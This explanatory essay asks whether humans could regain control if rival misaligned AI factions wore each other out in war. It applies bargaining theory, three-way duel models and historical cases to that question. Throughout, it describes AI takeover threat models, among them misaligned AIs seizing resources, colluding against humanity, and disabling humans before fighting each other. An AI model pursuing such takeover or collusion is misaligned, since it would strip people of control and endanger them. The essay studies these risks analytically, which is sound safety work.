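# Could humans regain control after rival AI systems exhaust each other in war?

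## The idea that a war among AI systems could give humans an opening

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and humanity at large do not share. Most writing on the danger is about whether people could stop one such system, or many acting together. A smaller and more scattered discussion is about what would happen to humans if several misaligned systems of comparable strength went to war with one another. The hopeful answer is that the war would destroy enough of the computers, power stations and factories the systems need that surviving humans, or an AI still on the human side, could take back control.

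### Misaligned AI, and why there might be several of them

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it over a vast number of trials towards behaviour that scores well. They don't write out its goals line by line, so it can end up with goals they didn't intend. An aligned AI is one that reliably acts for the humans it serves. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, there is no widely agreed method for producing one. A system with other goals may prefer a world in which it is fully in control.

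*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the reasoning of speakers on AI risk into chains of steps, counts 14 versions of the usual argument for expecting trouble, from 12 speakers. In this argument, a very capable system works towards its own objective. Staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any objective, so the system tends to pursue both. Most possible goals have no place for humans. The system therefore competes with humanity and, being more capable, displaces it, even without malice. The step about possible goals is the weak one, since training does not pick goals at random from everything imaginable.

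People close to the leading AI companies take the prospect of an AI takeover seriously. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and call the shots on Earth, and in which anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than such warnings suggest.

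Whether one system or several would reach that level depends partly on timing. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay that borrows from the study of international relations, compares how fast the first very powerful AI gains strength with how long the second takes to appear. If the first needs two years to become unchallengeable and a competitor arrives after two months, the world has at least two very powerful AIs. The gap between companies has looked closer to two months than two years. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts, saw a few companies competing for the lead, and its scenario for the following year puts two of them one month behind the leader.

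*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) uses the term "AI-oligopoly" for a world in which a small number of distinct AIs compete in a semi-stable balance. The essay distinguishes this from a world with one dominant AI and a world with almost countless AIs. The hope that war could give humans an opening applies to the oligopoly, since a single dominant AI would have no equal to fight. Here, an "AI faction" means one AI system, or a group acting together, that controls its own resources and is at war with another such system or group.

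If two companies both fail to give their AI systems human values, there is no particular reason for the systems to end up with the same values as each other, and systems with different plans for the same energy and raw materials would be in conflict. However, companies build their systems by very similar methods, so the systems might resemble one another more than any of them resembles a human, which could make conflict less likely. A conflict between AI systems would also not necessarily spare humans. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the case of two misaligned AIs in which one moves against humans first, to gain an edge over the other in a race for resources or control.

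### Who has raised the question

Holden Karnofsky's essay "AI could defeat all of us combined" argues that even AI systems no smarter than humans could overwhelm humanity through numbers and resources. In a comment, a reader asked whether humans could take advantage if several powerful AIs with competing goals emerged at about the same time. The reader suggested that fierce competition early on might give people time to react, but that a war between powerful AIs would be a pretty bad outcome regardless, much as human wars may sometimes benefit some animals without changing who shapes the world. Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the essay's scope, and saw no clear answer to whether AIs would coordinate more easily with each other than with people.

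A peacetime version of the same hope is that humans could play AI systems off against each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this plan before rejecting it. The plan's premise is that AIs misaligned with humanity have no loyalty to each other either. Because humans act first and choose the conditions in which each system starts work, they could arrange for an AI to benefit more often from betraying another AI than from betraying people. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines a city of sociopaths with a few children nominally in charge. The children benefit at first because the sociopaths are split into warring factions, but this probably would not last once the sociopaths could simply take the children's treasure.

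Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI takeover, goes further in a passage that appears in *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, a discussion of an essay by the economist Robin Hanson. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. These objections are all arguments that the AIs would not keep fighting, and they barely address what state the world would be in if the AIs did.

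*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes rival AIs that come close to war but make a deal instead. Two misaligned AIs face one aligned AI that works for the United States. The misaligned AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent and expect to fall behind as the American side uses more computing power. The aligned AI would probably win an all-out fight, but it wants to avoid the deaths and the risk of losing everything. Under the deal, the misaligned AIs leave Earth alone and take three quarters of outer space between them, while the aligned AI holds the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The three then design a fourth AI to enforce the terms. An author's note says that the deal could also plausibly have collapsed into world war, and that the scenario took the peaceful path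 largely because it was easier to model.

That other branch is the one the hope needs.

### The hope and its four conditions

Suppose no deal holds, and two or three factions of similar strength face each other, knowing that whichever disarms first may not survive. Each has more to lose from its rivals than from people, who are slow and weak by comparison, so it aims most of its weapons at the rivals. Its targets are data centres, power plants and chip factories, which are large and hard to move. AI systems cannot run without chips, data centres and electricity, but humans lived without electricity for nearly all of their history. Billions of people spread over every inhabited continent would also be hard to wipe out as a by-product of a war about something else, so people would still be there after the factions had wrecked one another.

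Surviving humans might also have help from an aligned AI. *Could a Single Rogue AI Destroy Humanity* describes Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", under which an aligned AI could fight for control just as hard as a rogue one. In the worst case, it would upload human minds to computer storage and keep them "on ice" until the war ended. The essay calls this dubious, and computer storage does seem unsafe in a war whose main targets are computers. The idea of an aligned AI fighting on humans' behalf is sounder, because an AI with its own machines could do much that survivors could not do alone.

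Put this way, the hope requires all four conditions to hold. Capacity means the compute, energy, manufacturing, labour and organisation that a side can actually use.

1. The factions fight until all of them are spent, with no early winner and no settlement. The name for this ending is mutual exhaustion: every faction has lost most of its capacity and none has won decisively.
2. Humans or an aligned AI come out of the war with more usable capacity than the factions have left.
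3. They keep that lead long enough to act on it, although the factions will be rebuilding too.
4. They can turn the lead into control, which includes finding and disabling every remnant, a remnant being a copy or part of a faction that survives the war and could grow again.

If the first three conditions hold, there is a period in which humans or an aligned AI are strong enough, relative to the factions, to take back control. The fourth condition is that they succeed. The next sections test the conditions in order and use the history of wars between stronger powers as a check.

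The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because it concerns what each side has left and not how much each side has lost. Let humans start with capacity *H* and lose a share *h* of it, while the factions together start with *A* and lose a share *a*. Humans come out ahead only if

*H*(1 − *h*) > *A*(1 − *a*).

In an invented case where the AI factions begin with 20 times the human capacity, they must lose more than 95 percent of it for humans to end up stronger, even if the war costs humans nothing. If humans lose half their capacity, the threshold rises to 97.5 percent, and if they lose nine tenths, to 99.5 percent. The thresholds are lower if the surviving factions stay enemies, because humans then need only outmatch the strongest one. With two equal factions, they fall to 90, 95 and 99 percent. A war could therefore ruin the AI factions by any ordinary standard and still leave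 humans weaker. Real capacity does not reduce to a single number, though, and a side with plenty of labour but no electricity may be unable to use what it has.

The probabilities of the conditions also multiply. If each condition had a 50 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 6 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, that rises to about 41 percent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show why a case for the hope cannot rest on its most convincing condition alone.

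An aligned AI improves humans' odds of regaining control at several points, provided it stays aligned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI that has been aligned may not stay that way, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. A war would be an extreme form of that competition.

The opposing view is that humans would lose more than the AIs, because people cannot go long without food, clean water and medicine, while a stored copy of an AI can be run again once there is new hardware. On this view, a war is more likely to end with one AI faction winning, or with surviving AIs rebuilding faster than people can, than with humans back in control.

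### Three things that "recovery" can mean

People who disagree about whether a war among AI systems could give humans an opening are sometimes talking about different outcomes. The least ambitious is survival, meaning that enough people live through the war to feed themselves and raise children, no matter who runs the world. Christiano treats survival and control as separate matters. In the lecture that Wells reports, he says a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination" even if nobody died.

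Humans would not necessarily survive a war just because machines were fighting it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional war in which countries program their "red lines" into fleets of drones. One crossing triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and the machines keep fighting while the countries' populations die out, leaving almost nobody alive. The scenario supports only the limited point that a war between machines can outlast the human populations involved, because it is fictional and its drones begin as the armies of human states, not as misaligned AIs.

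In a second meaning, humans regain bargaining power without ruling, because they hold something that the surviving factions need or have reason to fear. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) traces this leverage at first to whatever the AI still needs humans to supply, such as labour, chips or power. Once the AI no longer depends on people, their only leverage is their ability to harm or hinder it if bargaining fails. A self-sufficient AI, one with enough machines and industry to maintain and copy itself without any humans, has reached that stage.

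A faction that lost its robots and half its power plants in a war could need human electricians again. But according to the same paper's analysis, only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage, so human leverage would fade as the faction replaced its robots or as rival groups of survivors undercut each other. While it lasted, humans might have some influence, as small states do. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that humanity could keep some influence as a member of a coalition even where most of the powerful AIs are misaligned.

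Full control is the most demanding meaning of regaining control, and the one people usually imply when they talk of "taking back control". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems act with substantial autonomy towards objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. Full recovery would mean that people can again reliably do all three for every AI system that matters, and that no remnant can contest their control. The paper also finds little direct historical or empirical evidence on how conflict affects the likelihood of losing control. There must be even less evidence on regaining it through a war among AI systems, since no such war has ever been observed.

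The factions could lose control without humans regaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is not always zero-sum and that several parties can lose it at the same time. After a ruinous war, there might be no one in charge of much, with broken power grids, weapons still following old orders and a few damaged AIs in hiding.

Of the three outcomes, only full control requires all four conditions. People could survive without meeting any of them, for instance under a victorious faction that had no reason to kill them. To have a bargaining position, people would need something a faction cannot yet replace, but they would not need a lead.

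## Whether the warring AI systems would fight until both are spent

Rivals who fight until both are ruined end up with less than they could have shared at the start. If AI factions can foresee this, they have a reason to stop before both are exhausted, or not to fight at all. Yet human states do fight ruinous wars, and political scientists have a well-developed theory of why. They built it for states, but it applies to any two sides that can reason about what they would lose by fighting and have no authority above them, which would describe AI factions at least as well.

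### What a human opening does to the case for war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two sides that both know war is costly don't agree beforehand on something close to the result they expect from fighting. Suppose side A would win with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as fractions of the prize. A prefers peace if its share is above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers peace if A's share is below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The shares between those two figures form the bargaining range, where both sides prefer peace to fighting. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever war has any cost. The result assumes that the sides agree on the odds, that they can divide the prize, and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake.

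Suppose two equally strong AI factions dispute 100 units of compute, energy and industry. Fighting would use up 15 units from each side, and the winner would take the remaining 70. With even odds, each faction expects 35 units from war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 35.

Now suppose both factions foresee that humans, or an aligned AI, would retake 20 of the remaining 70 units while the winner was still weak. The factions would count these units as lost, just like those destroyed in the war. The winner would keep only 50, so each faction expects 25 from war, and the bargaining range widens from 35–65 to 25–75. In its full form, the hope is that humans take back everything. Factions that were certain of this would expect nothing from war and would prefer any deal to it. So the more they expect humans to retake after a war, the stronger their reason to settle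 before fighting one.

A faction would also weigh the humans' opening by its likelihood. A 10 percent chance that humans retake all 70 units counts as 7 units, which widens the range from 30 units to 37. This is a fairly weak incentive for peace that other factors could easily outweigh.

The game-theoretic model of humanitarian intervention in *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* implies that interventions which make war less destructive across the board raise the probability of conflict. Humans waiting to take over would lower that probability, because they make war worse for whoever fights it.

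A faction that took human recovery seriously might also disable humans before turning on its rival, instead of settling with that rival. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even an AI indifferent to people has a reason to remove them, since humanity left unchecked could build another superintelligence. A well-known plan for human recovery could therefore lead the factions to make peace or to attack people early, and neither gives humans a chance to regain control.

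### Hidden strength

Factions might miss a deal because they disagree about who would win. In the example, if each puts its own chance of victory at 80 percent, each expects 56 of the 70 remaining units, and no division of 100 units gives both sides 56. Sharing information might not resolve the disagreement, because each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and some strengths lose their value once the other side knows about them.

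Fearon illustrates this with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not convince the Russians by saying so, and explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled it. An AI faction with a secret way into its rival's computers would be in much the same position.

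In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common in a war between AIs and humans. Test scores don't show how likely an AI is to win a war, the weapons would be new, and neither side would have a record of earlier wars to learn from. The same would be true of a war between two AI factions. Goldstein also notes that humans and AIs analyse information differently, and that some people can't imagine an AI as a real opponent. Those problems would probably be smaller between two AIs, particularly if their makers had used similar methods.

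Uncertainty about each other's strength may start a war, but it doesn't explain a long one well. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that after a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's capabilities and resolve quite well. AI factions that learn quickly from each battle would presumably know this sooner. A war that lasts until both sides are spent therefore needs some other cause.

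Overconfidence helps the hope of a mutually exhausting war in one respect, because it can eliminate the range of bargains that both factions would prefer to fighting. In the example, this happens only if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than about 143 percent. At 90 and 60 percent, they expect 63 and 42 units from war, which together exceed the 100 units there are to divide. If they also expect humans to retake 20 units, no amount of confidence is enough, because even certain victory is worth only 50 units. But factions that overrate themselves may well underrate humans too. If they leave humans out of their calculations, the prospect of a human recovery does nothing to prevent the war, so the hope is most plausible when humans are more dangerous than the factions believe.

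### Deals that neither side can trust

Two sides that agree on the odds can still fight if they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, which is known as a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The prospect of future dealings does not deter them either, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

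A fast change in relative strength creates the same difficulty. Suppose one faction is building data centres faster than its rival. It can promise to share generously later, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise, and the rival may attack while it still can. Powell gives a test for when this happens. Let *D* be the rise in the growing side's chance of victory, and *d* the share of the prize that war destroys. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side attacks when

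*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

In the example, war destroys 30 percent of the prize, so *D* must be more than 43 percentage points. One faction would have to expect its equal's chance of victory to rise from 50 percent to more than 93 percent. If humans would also take 20 units, the factions' combined loss would be half the prize, and *D* would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. Between equals, the chance of victory can rise by at most 50 points, so under this test neither has a motive for a preventive attack once both expect their combined losses to exceed a third of the prize. Since the fighting already destroys 30 units, four units going to humans would be enough to remove the motive.

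By the same formula, if the factions expect to lose only 5 percent of the prize by fighting, a shift of just over 5 points is enough to start a war. Rational factions are therefore most likely to start wars they expect to be short and to do little damage. Such a war, if it goes as expected, leaves a strong winner. Humans would benefit only if it proved far more destructive than the factions expected.

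Powell applies the same test to first-strike advantage, the gap between a side's chance of victory if it attacks first and its chance if it waits to be attacked. At 30 percent destruction, the gap again has to exceed 43 points, as it would if a side had a 72 percent chance of winning as the attacker and 28 percent as the defender. Cyberattacks that disable a rival's defences all at once might create a gap that large, but they might also make the war short.

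The things AI factions would bargain over are sources of power. A faction that hands over a chip factory today is weaker in tomorrow's negotiation, as a country is after giving up high ground on its border. Such bargains can still work if each concession changes the balance only slightly, but they fail if a single concession changes it a lot. Powell puts the jump needed to ensure war at *d*/(1 − *d*), which is again 43 points in the example. If only a handful of plants make the most advanced chips, giving up one could cause a jump of that size.

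Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large, fast shifts of power when AI is involved. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may speed up their own improvement. But Goldstein's argument is about AIs pulling ahead of humans. Rapid improvement shifts power between AI factions only if one improves faster than the other. The shift could be very large if one makes a breakthrough first.

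Keeping the peace can also use up resources. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. In the example, if each faction had to commit 20 of its 50 units to defence permanently, peace would be worth 30 units to each, less than the 35 it expects from fighting. If humans stood to retake 20 units after a war, fighting would be worth only 25, and armed peace would again be the better choice.

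A dispute among three or more parties can lead to war even without these problems. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, finds that disputes among more than two states have ended in war about 15 percent of the time, against 2 percent for disputes between two. In Gallop's model, three parties want different policies and each can attack either of the others. Sometimes no policy satisfies all three, even though everyone knows the odds and every deal is binding.

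Third parties can prevent wars as well as cause them. Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, and three equally strong factions want 0, 0.2 and 1, with war costing each participant 0.1. The faction at 0 would rather fight the faction at 0.2 than accept anything above 0.2. The faction at 1 would rather fight the faction at 0 than accept anything below 0.4. No policy satisfies both. But if the faction at 1 is sure to join any war between the other two, the faction at 0 expects a much worse result from that war. It will then accept anything up to 0.5, which makes peace possible.

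Gallop limits the result to disputes over a policy that everyone has to live with. If the three are only dividing up goods, there is always some division that all of them prefer to war. AI factions that mainly want resources would make peace more easily than factions that disagree about how the world should be run.

### Would the AIs fight each other or divide the world?

The case for expecting war looks strongest if each AI's goals leave no room for anyone else's. In one online essay's model, such an AI must defeat humanity and then every other AI. Waiting makes the first task easier because the AI gathers strength, but it makes the second harder because companies release more AIs. A newer version of the same system is also a rival if its makers have changed its goals. If *P* is the chance of defeating humanity and there are *N* equally strong contenders, the AI's overall chance of success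 is *P*/*N*.

If *P* starts at 1 percent and doubles every year, while the number of contenders starts at one and grows by half each year, waiting three years raises the AI's overall chance from 1 percent to about 2.4 percent. If the two growth rates are swapped, waiting even one year cuts it to 0.75 percent, so the AI should attack at once, however poor its odds. Slow-growing AIs would therefore launch a string of desperate attacks, most of which would fail. Fast-growing AIs would wait, defeat humanity, and only then fight each other, when the people who might have gained from that war were already dead.

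The essay also gives payoffs for two AIs that can either attack each other or wait and grow. If both wait, each scores 50. If both attack, each scores 20. If only one attacks, it scores 51 and its rival scores 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because attacking scores higher whatever the rival does, so both attack and each ends up with 20 instead of 50. But attacking a waiting rival gains only one point over waiting. If open fighting let humans take two points from the attacker, attacking would score 49, and two AIs that each expected the other to wait would have no reason to attack.

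According to the essay, if there are many AIs, the others would combine against whichever one is closest to winning, perhaps with human help, and then against the next. That could protect people for some time. It is less clear that it would exhaust the AIs, since a large coalition can bring down a leader without ruining itself. The AIs would also still act together to protect things they all need, such as the electricity grid.

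Rival AIs could still make a deal even if their goals cannot coexist. Powell shows that when two sides can't divide a prize, both would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war than to fight, because the winner then gets the prize undamaged. Much of what an AI might want is also easy to divide. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, for example, rival AIs divide outer space among themselves. The obstacle to a deal is getting the loser of a lottery to accept the result.

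The common-sense argument that misaligned AIs would ally against humans is that they can negotiate with each other much faster than with people. While people wait for an answer to an offer, the AIs can meet many times, work out what the humans are planning, and make each other better offers. Humans lose out because they are absent from most of these negotiations. The AIs don't have to like or trust each other to do this, just as rival colonial powers could hate each other and still unite against the peoples between them.

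Fast communication would help AIs find a deal, but it is not enough to prevent a war because, as Fearon argues, rivals have reasons to lie, and they can lie quickly too. In a stronger version of the argument, the AIs inspect each other's code and build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted mix of their own. Once both had handed over all their resources, neither would have an army with which to break the deal. The dangerous time is before the handover, when either side could tamper with the successor or hold something back. Reading a rival's code might reveal its goals, but not necessarily a data centre it had hidden.

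If AIs could reliably verify each other's promises, most of their reasons for war would disappear, and humans would probably face a united group. Otherwise, the AIs would be in roughly the position of human states, which usually settle their disputes but sometimes fight.

Experiments in which current AI agents play bargaining games provide little evidence about whether warring AI systems would fight until both are spent. They can show whether agents tend to collude or betray one another under particular rules. But the loser of a laboratory game can normally play again, whereas the gunslinger problem arises because a loser may not survive. The agents also have no factories to lose and no way to hide an army. If they colluded, it would show that AIs can find a shared interest, which is some evidence against a long war, but not that they could trust each other with their survival.

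### Early victory, truce or exhaustion

If bargaining fails and war begins, one side might win before either is badly damaged. In the discussion that follows *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that AIs in conflict may need to develop fast or seize resources from people to win, since being a couple of days faster could give one AI a much larger share of everything. Soares replies that drawn-out fights over resources are unlikely, and attributes the disagreement to differing views on how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage.

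Neither Soares nor Christiano argues the point at length, but both positions weaken the hope that humans could regain control after the war. If Soares is right, the war produces a winner with most of its capacity intact. If Christiano is right, the war may last longer, but it is also the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Quick wins may lead to further wins, because a faction that captures working data centres can run its own copies on them. But a faction that expects to lose might destroy its machines first, as retreating armies destroy bridges.

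*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) offers the best theoretical case for exhaustion. In its model, two fully informed sides fight a series of battles and can make peace before any of them. Each battle uses up resources and may destroy one side, in which case the other takes whatever is left. A side that stops fighting exposes itself to a surprise attack. While both sides are rich, they keep fighting because the reward for a successful surprise is too large for any threat of retaliation to deter it. The reward shrinks as the war uses up their resources, until the threat of more fighting is enough to deter a surprise attack and peace can last. By then, the war may have used up more than the thing they were fighting over was worth.

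This fits the hope well, since both factions can be rational, know the odds and still fight until they are nearly spent. But they both have to survive that long. Let *p* be the chance that a battle destroys one of the sides, and *T* the largest number of battles that their combined resources could pay for. Another battle is certain as long as

*p*²(*T* − 1) + (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup> > 1.

If *p* is one half, this holds whenever *T* is 5 or more. Two sides with enough resources for 8 battles must therefore fight 4 before any peace can hold, and the chance that both survive all 4 is 1 in 16. Otherwise one of them wins outright. The chance that one side wins in the first battle is one half, and that would leave the winner with seven eighths of the combined resources.

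Less decisive battles make it easier for both sides to survive, but they also let peace hold sooner. If *p* is one tenth, a settlement is possible from the start, though not guaranteed, unless the two sides have enough resources for more than 100 battles. Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out that sides who would rather renegotiate than carry out a threat of total war may not believe each other's threats, which can prolong the fighting. Even so, mutual exhaustion requires a fairly narrow range of conditions, because the war has to be decisive enough to make peace dangerous but not so decisive that one side wins.

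Human wars seldom continue until both sides are spent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended without total military victory for either side, most often in a settlement between sides that could have fought on. Powell cites 78 wars between 1816 and 1985 that lasted about fifteen months on average, with 13 lasting three years or more. Civil wars tend to be longer. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. AI factions spread across the same countries and networks might resemble the sides in a civil war more than two states with a border between them. But a long war does not necessarily exhaust both sides, and machines could fight at a very different pace.

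The factions might also agree to limit the war during the fighting. Goldstein illustrates the choice with a game in which two sides score 0.4 each if both hold back and 0.1 each if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so they need an obvious line that both can recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. Goldstein fears that AIs and humans are too different to share such lines.

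Two AI factions would both depend on data centres and power plants, so a rule against attacking these facilities would be easy for each side to understand and copy. The hope that humans could regain control after the war depends on the facilities being destroyed, but a war fought under this rule would leave them standing without protecting human cities.

A truce would remain possible throughout the war, and it would become more attractive to both factions as humans recovered. The AIs would easily notice humans reoccupying power stations or restarting computers. Both factions would lose ground with each human gain and could prevent further losses by ending the war, so they might accept a deal even if they had rejected every one at the start. To prevent a truce, humans would have to hide their recovery or move faster than the two AIs could negotiate, which would be very difficult while the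 AIs could still communicate. Humans would have better prospects if the war had cut the factions' communications and broken up their chains of command. The scattered parts of each faction might then keep fighting because no one was left who could make peace on their behalf.

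## When third parties have gained from wars between stronger powers

If rival AI factions did keep fighting, humans would be a third party that could gain or suffer from a war between two stronger powers. Game theorists and sociologists have long studied this position, and history has many examples of it. On the whole, this research and history give more reason than bargaining theory does to hope that humans could regain control, but most of that support comes from third parties who were better placed than humans would be.

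### The third party who profits from a quarrel

The traditional Latin name for such a third party is *tertius gaudens*, "the third who rejoices". The German sociologist Simmel describes several ways to become one in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, an essay that appeared in English in 1902. In the simplest, two rivals hold each other in check, and the third takes something that one of them would otherwise have contested. Sometimes one rival helps the third party to spite the other, as when English Tories backed laws protecting workers partly to hurt Liberal factory owners. The rivals may also compete for the third party's support, and it then needs only enough strength to decide which of them wins. This is why a tiny party in a divided parliament can demand so much.

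A third party can gain in these ways even if the rivals don't exhaust each other. While AI factions were fighting, one of them might protect a human city in return for labour or access to a mine. This would give the humans some bargaining power but not control, and it would last only as long as the rivalry. Simmel notes that the third party loses its advantage once the other two unite. The advantage also disappears if one of them wins.

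Simmel adds that rivals who resemble each other do the most damage, because each knows where the other is weak. Similarity between AI systems might help them reach a deal, but by this reasoning it could also make a war between them more destructive.

### A duel between three people

A three-way duel illustrates the third party's advantage with numbers. Futility Closet (2010), a website of puzzles and curiosities, describes one from a 1971 book by David Silverman, who asked whether it held a lesson for international relations. The weakest player hits a third of the time, the middle player two thirds of the time, and the strongest every time. They take turns firing in that order until only one is alive.

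The weakest does best by firing into the air. The middle player then shoots at the strongest, who would otherwise kill the middle player on the next turn. If this shot hits, the weakest fires first in a duel with the middle player and wins with probability 3/7. If it misses, the strongest kills the middle player, and the weakest gets a single shot at the strongest. The weakest therefore survives with probability

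2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63,

or about 40 percent. The middle player's chance is 24/63 and the strongest's is 14/63. If the weakest shot at the strongest straight away, its own chance would fall to 31 percent, because a hit would leave it facing the middle player's next shot.

The result does not depend on these exact numbers. *Distribution of winners in truel games*, a paper on three-way duels, finds that the least accurate player can have the best chance of winning whether players fire in a fixed order or a random one. But for some hit rates, that player should aim at the strongest player instead of holding fire.

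But the weakest player in the puzzle is not very weak. With a hit rate of 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 3, its chance of survival drops to about 6.5 percent. The puzzle also assumes that a shot aimed at one player never hits another, which is a poor description of war. Suppose each shot that the two stronger players fire at each other also has a 0.3 chance of killing the bystander, whether or not it hits its target. If the bystander still holds fire, it can win in two ways:

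- It survives the middle player's shot, which kills the strongest, and then wins the duel with the middle player: 0.7 × 2/3 × 3/7 = 0.20.
- It survives the middle player's miss and the strongest player's reply, and then hits the strongest: 0.7 × 1/3 × 0.7 × 1/3 ≈ 0.05.

The bystander's total chance of survival is about 25 percent, while the middle player's rises to 47 percent and the strongest's to 28 percent. The bystander still does best by holding fire, since shooting at the strongest would give it only a 22 percent chance. A risk of just over 2 percent per shot is enough to put the bystander behind the middle player, and a risk above about 26 percent makes it the least likely of the three to survive. The corresponding risk for humans would depend largely on how many people died when a war destroyed their power, water and food supplies.

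### Exhaustion and close matches

The duel leaves out exhaustion, because whoever wins the first fight shoots as well as before. Exhaustion matters in a simple game with three gladiators, whose strengths are 3, 4 and 5. When two fight, the weaker dies and the stronger loses as much strength as the weaker had. Whichever two fight first, the gladiator who stayed out wins. For example, if 5 fights 4, the winner has a strength of 1 left and then loses to 3.

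Humans could end up stronger than the winner of a war between two much stronger AI factions only if the factions were closely matched. Suppose the factions have 20 units of strength between them, humans have 1, and each faction loses one unit for every unit it destroys. If the factions start with 11 and 9, the winner keeps 2 units and is still twice as strong as humans. For humans to end up stronger, the gap between the factions must be less than 1 unit.

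The gladiator rule also puts the winner's losses on the high side. Around the time of the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a "square law" for battles in which both sides can aim at each other. Under that law, the winner would keep √(11² − 9²), or about 6.3 units. The factions would then have to start within 0.05 units of each other for humans to end up stronger than the winner.

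### A model in which the third can stay out

In the duel and the gladiator game, the players have to fight. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, let them choose. Their model is about three members of a junta, the small group that takes power after a coup, but they expect similar patterns in wars between states. The three shares of power add up to 1, and in peacetime each member receives benefits equal to its share. In a fight, an attacker of strength *a* beats a defender of strength *d* with probability

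*a*<sup>α</sup> / (*a*<sup>α</sup> + *d*<sup>α</sup>),

where a higher α means that the stronger side wins more reliably. Losers drop out for good, and nobody can make a binding promise about later rounds.

When α is above 1 and two members fight, the third member never joins the stronger side. If it is weak enough, it always stays out, because it then has to survive one fight instead of two. A somewhat stronger third member may join the weaker side, since it would rather face that side afterwards.

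A war between stronger rivals can leave a bystander worse off than peace would, even if staying out is its best choice. Suppose two rivals have 45 percent of the power each, the bystander has 10 percent, and α is 2. After the rivals fight, the bystander's chance of beating the survivor is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.45²), or about 5 percent. In peacetime it would have received 10 percent of the benefits. The bystander's expected loss goes to the rivals, whose expected shares each rise from 45 to almost 48 percent.

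These figures assume that fighting does not weaken the winner. If the winner had only a fifth of its strength left, the bystander's chance would rise to 55 percent. Polborn and Polborn leave the effect of such losses to future research, and note that a winner might instead gain resources from its victory, as an AI faction would from captured data centres.

In one worked example, three members hold shares of 10, 40 and 50 percent, and war destroys part of the prize, with more destroyed when the sides are evenly matched. If war destroyed nothing, all three would keep the peace. With the destruction included, the strongest attacks the weakest, because such a lopsided fight destroys little. The middle member stands aside, knowing that the two survivors will then find a war with each other too destructive. AI factions that feared exhausting each other might likewise remove humans first and then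 make peace.

### When three great powers shared a region

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) examines three periods in which exactly three great powers dominated a region. Motin argues that such systems are more violent than those with two great powers or many. The two weaker powers tend to side against the strongest, and when one power collapses, the other two race to seize what it had.

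In one of these periods, the weakest of three states won. Northern China split in two in the 530s. The western state had about 7 million people, compared with 20 million in the eastern state and 11 million in Liang, to the south. A rebellion in 547 drew the eastern state and Liang into war, and a civil war in Liang followed. Mountains helped protect the western state from the eastern one, and it took large parts of Liang's territory. It also reformed its army, which grew from around 50,000 soldiers in the 550s to 170,000 by 575, and it conquered the eastern state in 577.

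Three centuries earlier, the strongest power had won by waiting. Wei had about 35 million people and its rival Shu about 5.5 million. Shu wore itself out attacking Wei until 258, and Wei conquered it in 263–264. Wu, the third power, rushed troops to Shu's border to seize what it could, but by then Wei was too strong for Wu to catch up.

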